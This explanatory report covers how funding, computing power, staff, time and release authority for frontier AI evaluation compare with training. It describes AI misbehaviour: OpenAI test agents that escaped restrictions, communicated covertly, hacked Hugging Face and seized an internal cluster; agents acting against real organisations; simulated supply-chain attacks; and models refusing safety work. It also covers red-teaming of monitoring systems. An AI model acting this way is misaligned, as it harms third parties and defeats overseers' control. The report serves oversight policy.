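# How to give AI model evaluation the same priority as training: funding, legal duties and incentives

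## What evaluation is, who does it and what parity with training could mean

AI model evaluation means testing or investigating an AI model, or the practices of the company that trains it (its developer), to find out what the model can do, how it behaves and what risks it poses. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Developers put far more money, computing power, staff and time into training these models than anyone puts into evaluating them. Parity means giving evaluation a priority comparable to training, though its advocates do not always mean the same thing by it.

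### Training a model and testing it

To train a frontier model, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Over weeks or months, software running on thousands of specialised chips adjusts the weights until the network predicts a huge body of text and other data well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, the company's models learn to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning. The developer does not program the resulting abilities by hand, so when training ends it does not know everything the model can do and has to find out by experiment.

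Evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) also count red-teaming and risk assessments for particular fields as evaluation. In red-teaming, people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

A test built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, shows the steps of an evaluation. AISI wanted to know whether a model could attack a company's computer network on its own. It already had puzzles in which a model must find a hidden string of text in a target computer, but those test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network described in *Our evaluation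 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A model gets up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per attempt and is scored on the number of steps it completes. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts.

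Three months later AISI ran the test again with its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to offer for download by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the path once in 10 attempts, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. For that comparison the evaluators switched off the US models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide ability. This is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulation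 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had deliberately included a workable path. The result therefore supports a claim about poorly defended networks but doesn't show whether Kimi K3 could attack well-defended ones.

### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and company practice

"The Last Ones" is a test of capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tries to get it to. A capability score means little without a comparison, often with human experts. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, written by virologists for the non-profit SecureBio. The 36 experts who had taken the test averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, a score that roughly one expert in five exceeds. Astra scored 55.78%. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, the model exceeded the warning threshold on three of four such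 biology tests, and the company treated it as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, a level that calls for extra safeguards.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to do harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four frontier models in the role of coding assistant inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to engage with the safety work. These results depend heavily on the scenario the evaluator invents. OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI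 models. Both findings can be true because the scenarios differed, which is a fair argument for having more than one evaluator.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors meant to prevent people from misusing a model's capabilities. Evaluators have to measure safeguards and capabilities separately, because a raw score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused more than 90% of the questions in a SecureBio test on dangerous pathogens. When SecureBio (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI switched off its content filter so that the evaluators could measure what the model knew. Three biologists then spent about 22 hours talking to the model to see what it would refuse. The refusals mostly held, but an innocent framing could weaken them, and the model sometimes said it wouldn't do a task and then solved part of it. SecureBio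 did not systematically try to break the safeguards, so it drew no conclusion about whether they would stop a determined attacker.

The remaining kind of evaluation examines the company. In October and November 2026 METR, a non-profit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report. Reviewers of this kind judge the developer's evidence and reasoning. METR's *Updates* also list two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents working inside each company. These exercises fall between evaluating safeguards and evaluating company practice, and both revealed new vulnerabilities.

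### Who does the evaluating

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Their teams see a model first, can test it during training and know how it was made, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field of outside evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, among the oldest, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. It focuses on what models can do without human help and on risks from developers' internal use of them. Apollo Research, which started as a non-profit in London, is known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Transluce is a research non-profit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio covers biology, and Redwood Research studies how people could lose control of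 AI systems.

Commercial firms sell similar work. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor solved 34. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

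Government evaluators include AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. They can bring classified knowledge of threats, which private evaluators mostly lack. But even a public authority may run a test without deciding what it should measure. In a study of joint testing by government institutes, Adan and colleagues give the AI Office as their example of a body that ran tests others had designed. They call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, can run and repeat the tests themselves, and can continue their work from one year to the next.

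### Five meanings of parity

People usually measure parity by spending, because budgets are easy to compare. By this measure, parity would mean that spending on evaluation is in reasonable proportion to spending on training. The two amounts need not be equal, because few tests cost nearly as much as a training run.

Computing power needs separate treatment because the amount an evaluator uses affects the measured capability. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further through the simulated network up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected it to go further with more. An evaluator limited to a tenth of that will underestimate what the model could do for an attacker with a large budget.

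Staff means people who can design a test, read through what a model did and tell a real failure from a fault in the set-up. Automated tests save some of this labour, but expert red-teaming still needs it, as do uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

Calendar time is how long evaluators have with a model before a decision is due. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave one to two weeks for light automated testing, including quality checks and writing up, and several weeks for the most thorough kind. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several outside evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days and cut back its plans, then received four days.

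Authority over release is the power to delay or stop a model's release, or to attach conditions to it. For Astra, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided. Outside evaluators supplied findings.

A developer could truthfully claim parity in computing power while leaving its evaluation team short of people, money, time and authority. Suppose 400 people train a model for six months, and the developer then turns over all the same chips to an evaluation team of 15. The team has little money for outside experts, eight working days before a launch date that the chief executive has already announced, and only a right to advise. Fifteen people cannot read what that many chips produce in eight days, and they don't have time to run an uplift study. If they find something alarming on the seventh day, they can only write a memo.

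AISI is in a similar but milder position. By its own account, it had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world by 2024. But when it tested Astra, it could not complete its tests of how easily people can monitor the model during long tasks, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, published about a week after Astra's release, reports the first time AISI was left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

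The five are not interchangeable. With money, evaluators can get computing power quickly and skilled staff more slowly. But only the developer, or a law that binds the developer, can give them time with an unreleased model or a say in whether to release it.

### Where the demand came from

The idea took its present form in 2023. In May, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several developers and research groups published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities and for a model's inclination to use them, and let the results guide decisions on training, release and security. In September, METR set out the elements of "responsible scaling policies", an early form of what are now called safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes rules on which test results trigger which precautions. AISI began building its team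 in November.

Much of the testing that followed took place shortly before a model's public release. METR objected in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before release, while the company is using it internally. The events of summer 2026, which happened during an evaluation, confirmed this.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company was training several research models that it never meant to release. Copies of these models, working as agents on separate tasks, found a way to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, both in violation of their restrictions. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the people who dealt with it had not learned the significance of what that team had noticed. They repaired the affected system, and testing resumed.

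The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 very hard hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. By 8 July, agents stuck on these tasks had re-established contact with one another and with the internet, and they went looking for the answers elsewhere. From 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and spread through its servers over the following days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports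 that Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion when OpenAI contacted it. The agents gained nothing from the attack, since many already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted.

This evaluation fell short in containment, monitoring and passing a warning from the people who saw it to the people who could act. It did not lack computing power, as OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of it had driven the incident. A test scheduled before public release would not have caught the model chiefly responsible, because that model was an internal prototype, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed a week after its first announcement.

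OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the three of them spent six days on the company's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

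Outside evaluators face this hazard too. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests, which covered seven models and 122 runs, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Before that disclosure, and within days of OpenAI's announcement, six members of the US House from both parties had proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report carried by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

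## How far evaluation lags behind training, and why

The simplest measure of the gap is the amount of a resource that goes into evaluation (E) divided by the amount that goes into training (T) over the same period: r = E / T. This ratio can be calculated separately for money, computing power, staff and calendar time, but not for authority over release, which doesn't come in amounts. The hard part is deciding whose evaluation to count and what to call training, and finding figures for either.

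### Money

Outsiders mostly had to guess at T until 2026, when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts the cost of running Claude for customers, which was $2.38 billion for paying customers and at most $640 million for free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

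For E, take METR. In mid-August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That gives

r = $71 million / $5,930 million ≈ 1.2%

This figure is too high if METR takes longer than six months to spend the whole sum; if the money lasts two years, the ratio drops to 0.3%. It is also too high because it counts all of METR's work against one developer, though METR evaluates OpenAI's models too. But it leaves out other evaluators, which makes it too low. The denominator could be too high, because it includes Anthropic's own safety tests and its engineers' everyday use of Claude, or too low, because it leaves out researchers' salaries.

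Adding OpenAI deals with the second problem. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron believes most likely covers training. Half of that payment plus Anthropic's half-year figure comes to about $11.2 billion. METR's commitments, spread over two years, are 0.16% of that. Even if three dozen evaluation organisations each had METR's 2024 income of $13.6 million, which is probably more than most of them have, the ratio would be only about 2%. These ratios exclude the budgets of government bodies such as CAISI and AISI.

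The trend is less clear. Jacobs' *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* puts OpenAI's research and development costs at $7.81 billion in 2024. METR's income that year equalled 0.17% of that. If METR now spends $35 million a year, that is 0.18% of OpenAI's research and development costs for 2025, so the ratio has hardly changed even though METR's funding has multiplied. The ratio may since have fallen, because training costs kept rising. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, with nearly $10 billion of it in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic has also signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

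METR relies on donors. It announced backing from a funding collective that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026: capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. Nine months later, METR had commitments of nearly five times that total. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

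### Computing power, staff and time

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly disclose how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. During the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Treating the other 94% as training gives a safety-to-training ratio of 6.4%. The ratio for evaluation must be lower, because safety work also includes research on making models safer. If evaluation took half of the safety compute, its ratio would be 3.2%. However, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls its figures conservative and says that compute is an imperfect measure of safety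 effort, since some safety research depends more on human expertise.

Six percent of the $5.93 billion is roughly $356 million in half a year. This assumes that the sample week was typical and that Anthropic's accountants and researchers defined "research" the same way, which they may not have. The figure is rough, but it is five times everything METR raised in a similar period. So most of the money for finding out whether models are dangerous is probably spent inside the developers, where outsiders can't track it. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

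The staff ratio is easier to calculate. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees and Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so the ratio is below 1%. Many of Anthropic's employees work in sales, recruiting or accounting. If only a third work on models, the ratio rises to 2.8%, though this covers only one developer and doesn't count its internal evaluators as evaluation staff. METR's commitments equal more than $1.4 million per employee, which suggests that METR is now shorter of people than of money.

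Comparing evaluation with training by calendar time means little without the number of people working during that time. If a training run takes six months, or 130 working days, the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary would be 15% of that, and the four days that SecureBio had with Astra would be 3%. METR's three-week attacks on the developers' monitoring systems would come to 12%, but one person did the work at Anthropic and two did it at OpenAI.

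### What an evaluation costs

A developer that wanted to raise its ratio would find most tests cheap by its standards. The best public accounts of what tests cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project that runs AI agents through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 for one attempt at one task and about $500 for one model on one benchmark, but costs vary widely around these averages. The prices below, also from Hugging Face, are for running one agent through a whole benchmark once.

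| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customer service | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Carry out a general assistant's tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Solve 7 research engineering problems, with up to 8 hours for each | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each | about $5,500 |
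| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers from scratch | about $9,500 |

Running an evaluation once isn't enough, because agents perform inconsistently. On one version of TAU-bench, an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% when it had to get the same task right eight times. Running everything eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to $320,000 and PaperBench's to more than $75,000 for a single agent.

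Human labour costs more than running agents. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with people, using 71 attempts by experts as its human baseline. If each attempt took the full eight hours and experts were paid $100 an hour, their time alone would cost about $57,000, nearly 70 times the most expensive single pass by an agent. A baseline can be reused, but evaluators have to keep commissioning new tasks. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) studied pay for more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1, which supplies such experts. These professionals earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while routine tasks paid almost no premium. The figures come from one platform and mix evaluation with training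 work, so they are better evidence that people who can write difficult tasks are scarce than of what a given test will cost.

These amounts are tiny for a company with Anthropic's budget. The eight-fold HAL sweep would take about 0.005% of the $5.93 billion. But many others can't afford these prices. A single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's travel budget for a year, and according to Hugging Face's article, a publishable comparison of six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. If the money ratio rose to 10%, outside evaluators could afford almost any test they wanted. A developer would have nearly $600 million to spend every half-year, enough for about 1,850 of those sweeps, and could only use it sensibly by paying for more expensive work: long elicitation, human studies and specialists.

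### Why testing gets dearer at the frontier and cheaper behind it

The price of a *given* ability falls fast. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance becomes between 9 and 900 times cheaper each year. An evaluation that needs $1 million of model use today would need about $111,000 in a year at the slow end of that range and about $1,100 at the fast end. Cottier was unsure whether the trend would last.

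Thorough testing of the newest models nonetheless remains expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year on Cottier's estimate. Reasoning models do better with more computing power per problem, as AISI saw with Claude Mythos Preview, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to keep buying more until the score stops rising. Testing would be cheaper after a year's wait, but by then attackers could also use the model more cheaply. Evaluators who pay the higher price now get warning of what many people will be able to do cheaply later.

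Evaluators also can't save as much money by shortening tests as they once could. When tests were lists of questions, they could drop most of the questions. Researchers found that HELM, a large benchmark from 2022, gave nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. For agents, which take many steps on each task, the best comparable method reduces computing by a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general method exists for reducing it in tests where the agent has to train a model.

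Then the tests themselves wear out. Esposito and Zhang describe this with a small model. The power of a test item to tell one frontier model from another is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked into training data or become something developers optimise for. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals capability. A question that every leading model answers reveals nothing about which is better, and neither does one that they all fail. As c rises, old items slide off the peak, and evaluators need new ones with θ close to the new c. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few people can write the hardest ones. It follows that the cost of keeping a benchmark useful rises ever more steeply too.

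The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. The pay data from micro1 fit it but can't establish the shape of the curve, and AI systems that write and check hard problems themselves could flatten the curve. Dangerous capabilities complicate the conclusion further, because a regulator may care only whether a model passes a fixed level of danger, not which of two models is better at virology. A test of that threshold can stay useful after every model passes it, although it can't show how far beyond it they have gone.

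### How a good ratio can mislead

A developer could report a high evaluation ratio without running a single test for danger, because engineers also evaluate a model repeatedly during training to see whether it is improving. Pythia, a family of 16 small open models, came with 154 saved versions of each, or 2,464 in all. Researchers calculated that running a standard set of tests on every version could cost more than training the models had, which would put Pythia's evaluation ratio above 1. These tests served research into how models learn, and a company can incur similar costs while tuning a product.

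Reinforcement learning makes the accounting harder still, because the same automatically graded task can be used for training or as a capability test. If a company commissions 500 simulated networks for a model to attack, it can measure the model on them this month and train on them the next. An accountant could defend recording the cost under either E or T, and a company that wanted to look careful would choose E. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, training on the networks also pushes z towards 1, so they stop being a useful test even if the company recorded them as evaluation.

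Expensive evaluations can also be poor ones. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 to evaluate and reached 40% accuracy, while another cost $171 and reached 42%. An agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original TAU-bench. HAL found leaked data in one of its set-ups, removed it, and later paused new evaluations to work on reliability. Duplication also inflates total spending. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, and most of them never publish the detailed results that would save the next one from paying again. An evaluator who learns the same thing with a hundredth of the computing, as the HELM researchers did, lowers the ratio of evaluation spending to training spending.

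Anyone who writes a ratio into a contract or a rule should therefore define E narrowly. A workable definition would count a test only if the team planned it to inform a decision about risk, and would exclude any task that the developer also trains on. It should count the developer's own work separately from outsiders' work, because a combined total can include $300 million of the developer's work and nothing from outsiders. Someone other than the developer has to check the classification. Anthropic has said that its embedded evaluators will monitor measures such as its compute allocation, though developers so far have no standard method for producing such measures.

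### Why developers under-invest

Tests cost so little next to training that cost alone can't explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that one party pays for an evaluation and many others benefit. A good test of whether a model can help build a pathogen is useful to rival developers, governments, customers and the public. The company that commissioned it receives only a share of that value, which Esposito and Zhang write as α, a number between 0 and 1. The company stops spending when another dollar yields only a dollar of benefit to itself, though society would gain from more spending until another dollar yields only a dollar of benefit to everyone combined.

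A company's underspending on evaluation can be larger than its share of the benefit suggests. Suppose that spending I million dollars on evaluation is worth 20√I million dollars to everyone combined. The best amount to spend is then $100 million, since each extra dollar beyond that returns less than a dollar. A company that captures a tenth of the benefit gains only 2√I million dollars from the same work, so it stops at $1 million, which is 1% of the best amount. The square root is only an illustration, and other curves would give different numbers, but the company spends too little under any curve with diminishing returns.

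Leaving testing to developers is also a problem because, although they know more about their models than any regulator, insurer or customer, they decide how much to find out. A bad result may delay a launch, or be used in court years later as proof that the company knew. If outsiders can't distinguish a developer that searched and found nothing from one that never searched, the developer gets little credit for searching. And since a company can lose no more than it owns, it has no financial incentive to consider the part of a catastrophe's damage that exceeds its assets.

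What employees know doesn't easily reach outsiders either. Two of three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

Competition makes time the scarcest resource. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If holding back a new model for four weeks reduced revenue over that period by 5%, Anthropic would lose about $260 million, more than three times what METR raised. The 5% is a guess, but at any similar rate, the delay would cost a developer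 far more than the tests run during it. This may be why developers have been more willing to give evaluators computing power and desks than time.

No single company can easily escape this race, because one that waits loses customers to those that don't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but not to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too. One would expect this position from a firm in a race, even one that sincerely wants to stop.

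The last cause is the labour market. Most people who can design a hard test of an AI agent could also help to build one. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Universities might have supplied independent evaluators, but about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Non-profits are poorly placed to compete for staff with companies that earn so much per employee. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was more than $6.6 million per employee, so its revenue for every two employees was about as much as METR received in all of 2024.

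### Why developers test anyway

Developers do a good deal of testing, though these arguments would predict almost none. One reason is that a model that deletes a client's files is hard to sell. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, argues that "model misbehavior" bears on whether the companies can keep growing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The same newspaper reported that OpenAI held back a new model in late September after it did poorly in safety evaluations. So competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns, at least in the months after a public disaster.

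Commercial demand, however, favours some tests over others. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Buyers of AI will pay to learn which model reads contracts best, but hardly any have a reason of their own to pay for a test of whether a model could help someone else attack a power grid. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, makes the same distinction between narrow assurance services, which the market supports, and safety evaluations, which need grants, state contracts or legal backing.

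Leicht also identifies publicity as a motive for testing. A finding that a new model can scheme or hack makes news, and investors take it as a sign that the model is powerful. Developers can amplify such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results go into a system card. They gain less from careful work on how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because a headline about a 1% rate reads much like one about 50%. On this account, publicity gives developers a reason to test but pulls them towards dramatic demonstrations of capability. Leicht was writing in the period after OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and parts of the argument have held up better than others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they demonstrated their capability in a way the company would not have chosen as publicity.

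Alarming results of this kind are also easy to interpret in opposite ways. Someone already worried about scheming sees a model that schemed, while a sceptic sees a model that researchers had prompted to scheme. Leicht doubts that lawmakers could agree on a threshold for action while this ambiguity persists. Sceptics can also point to the funding, since some of the donors who support evaluators also support groups that lobby for compulsory evaluation. Leicht would prefer evaluators to be profit-making firms with no stake in policy, hired by governments or civil society. That would answer the charge that evaluators are lobbying for their own income, but it would lose donors who are willing to pay for tests that no customer wants.

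Leicht worries most that evaluation will grow while no decisions depend on the results. Developers publish worrying results, release the model anyway, and no visible disaster follows. After several rounds, opponents of regulation can point out that evaluators were worried last time too. Either the models were dangerous and the evaluators should have called for a halt, or the results only indicated where the technology was heading and the alarm was premature. Leicht thought the second was true of the models of that time and wanted each evaluation to end in a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 shows that a bad result can stop a release. But a developer that raised all its ratios and still released every model would teach the public to ignore the tests.

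## Budgets, time and authority inside the developer

A developer's managers could remove some of these obstacles without waiting for a law or a donor. They could reserve money or computing power for evaluation, set a minimum testing period, have evaluators report to someone with no launch date to meet, require a review before each new use of a model, or pay staff for finding problems. Developers have tried most of these since 2023, with mixed results.

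### A reserved share of money or computing power

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, Science, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research and training costs in the first half of 2026 would be nearly $2 billion, five or six times the rough estimate given earlier for its safety work. But the target covers safety work of every kind, so a company could reach it without giving its evaluators any money.

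A floor like this is easy to run. The finance department sets the amount aside at the start of the year, and product teams can't draw on it. The company gives up the research it would otherwise have done. Companies mostly evade a floor by exploiting loose definitions or the lack of anyone to enforce it, and OpenAI's attempt had both weaknesses.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20%.

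Even if OpenAI had delivered everything it pledged, the commitment would have been smaller than it seemed, because "to date" limited it to 20% of the computing power OpenAI held in mid-2023. If a company's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the pledged amount is 20% / g^t of the total after t years. If computing power triples every year, that share is 2.2% after two years.

Anthropic's first safety framework, also from 2023, set a much smaller floor of 1% of compute for elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced that figure in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. The new rule better fits the purpose of testing, which is to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. But a comparison with an imagined attacker is hard to check, whereas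 an outsider with access to the accounts could check the 1%. A compute floor alone would not have fixed every weakness in the tests, though. In the same update, Anthropic admitted that some of them had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts.

A percentage is harder to evade when it is tied to a particular activity. In August 2026 OpenAI said it now required automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The computing power for monitoring therefore grows with the workload. Monitoring is not evaluation, but a developer could fund evaluation the same way, for example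 by transferring an amount equal to 5% of a training run's cost to the evaluation team before the run starts. Research teams would then have a reason to describe large runs as small experiments, so someone would have to check how runs are classified.

### A minimum testing period

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company could now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up and added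 slower investigations by experts.

That is a fair answer for tests that already exist, but automation helps less with failures that nobody has thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a small group of employees using a model trained for long tasks had seen new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it learned. Long tasks also limit how far a company can shorten its testing schedule. If one attempt takes two days, a tester can run a thousand attempts in parallel but still has to wait two days for the results, so a five-day window leaves room for two rounds at most. Outside testers have not regained the months they once had. SecureBio got four days with Astra, more than a year after the newspaper's report.

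A useful rule would start the evaluation period when evaluators receive the version the company means to release, with working access and the tools users will have, and restart it after any substantial change. The period could last 20 business days, which AEF-1 says is often necessary. At the loss rate guessed earlier, a four-week delay would cost Anthropic around $260 million in revenue. A developer can reduce that loss by testing near-final versions while it prepares the launch and saving the last days for confirmation. But this also lets a company evade the rule by testing an early version thoroughly and releasing a later one. It can also call a new model an update, or give the full period to a team too small to use it.

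Requiring frequent tests can conflict with requiring long ones. Anthropic's first framework called for testing every three months. The company finished one round three days late, and said the schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. It extended the interval to six months.

### Reporting lines and pay

A separate reporting line gives evaluators a boss who isn't responsible for the launch and can take a dispute to the board. It adds a few senior salaries and slows the developer down somewhat. It is weakest where the safety and product lines meet, usually in the chief executive's office.

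OpenAI's leadership decides with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, as it did with Astra. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, adds oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and the company's policy does not provide for disagreement between them. After approving a risk report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the seven directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

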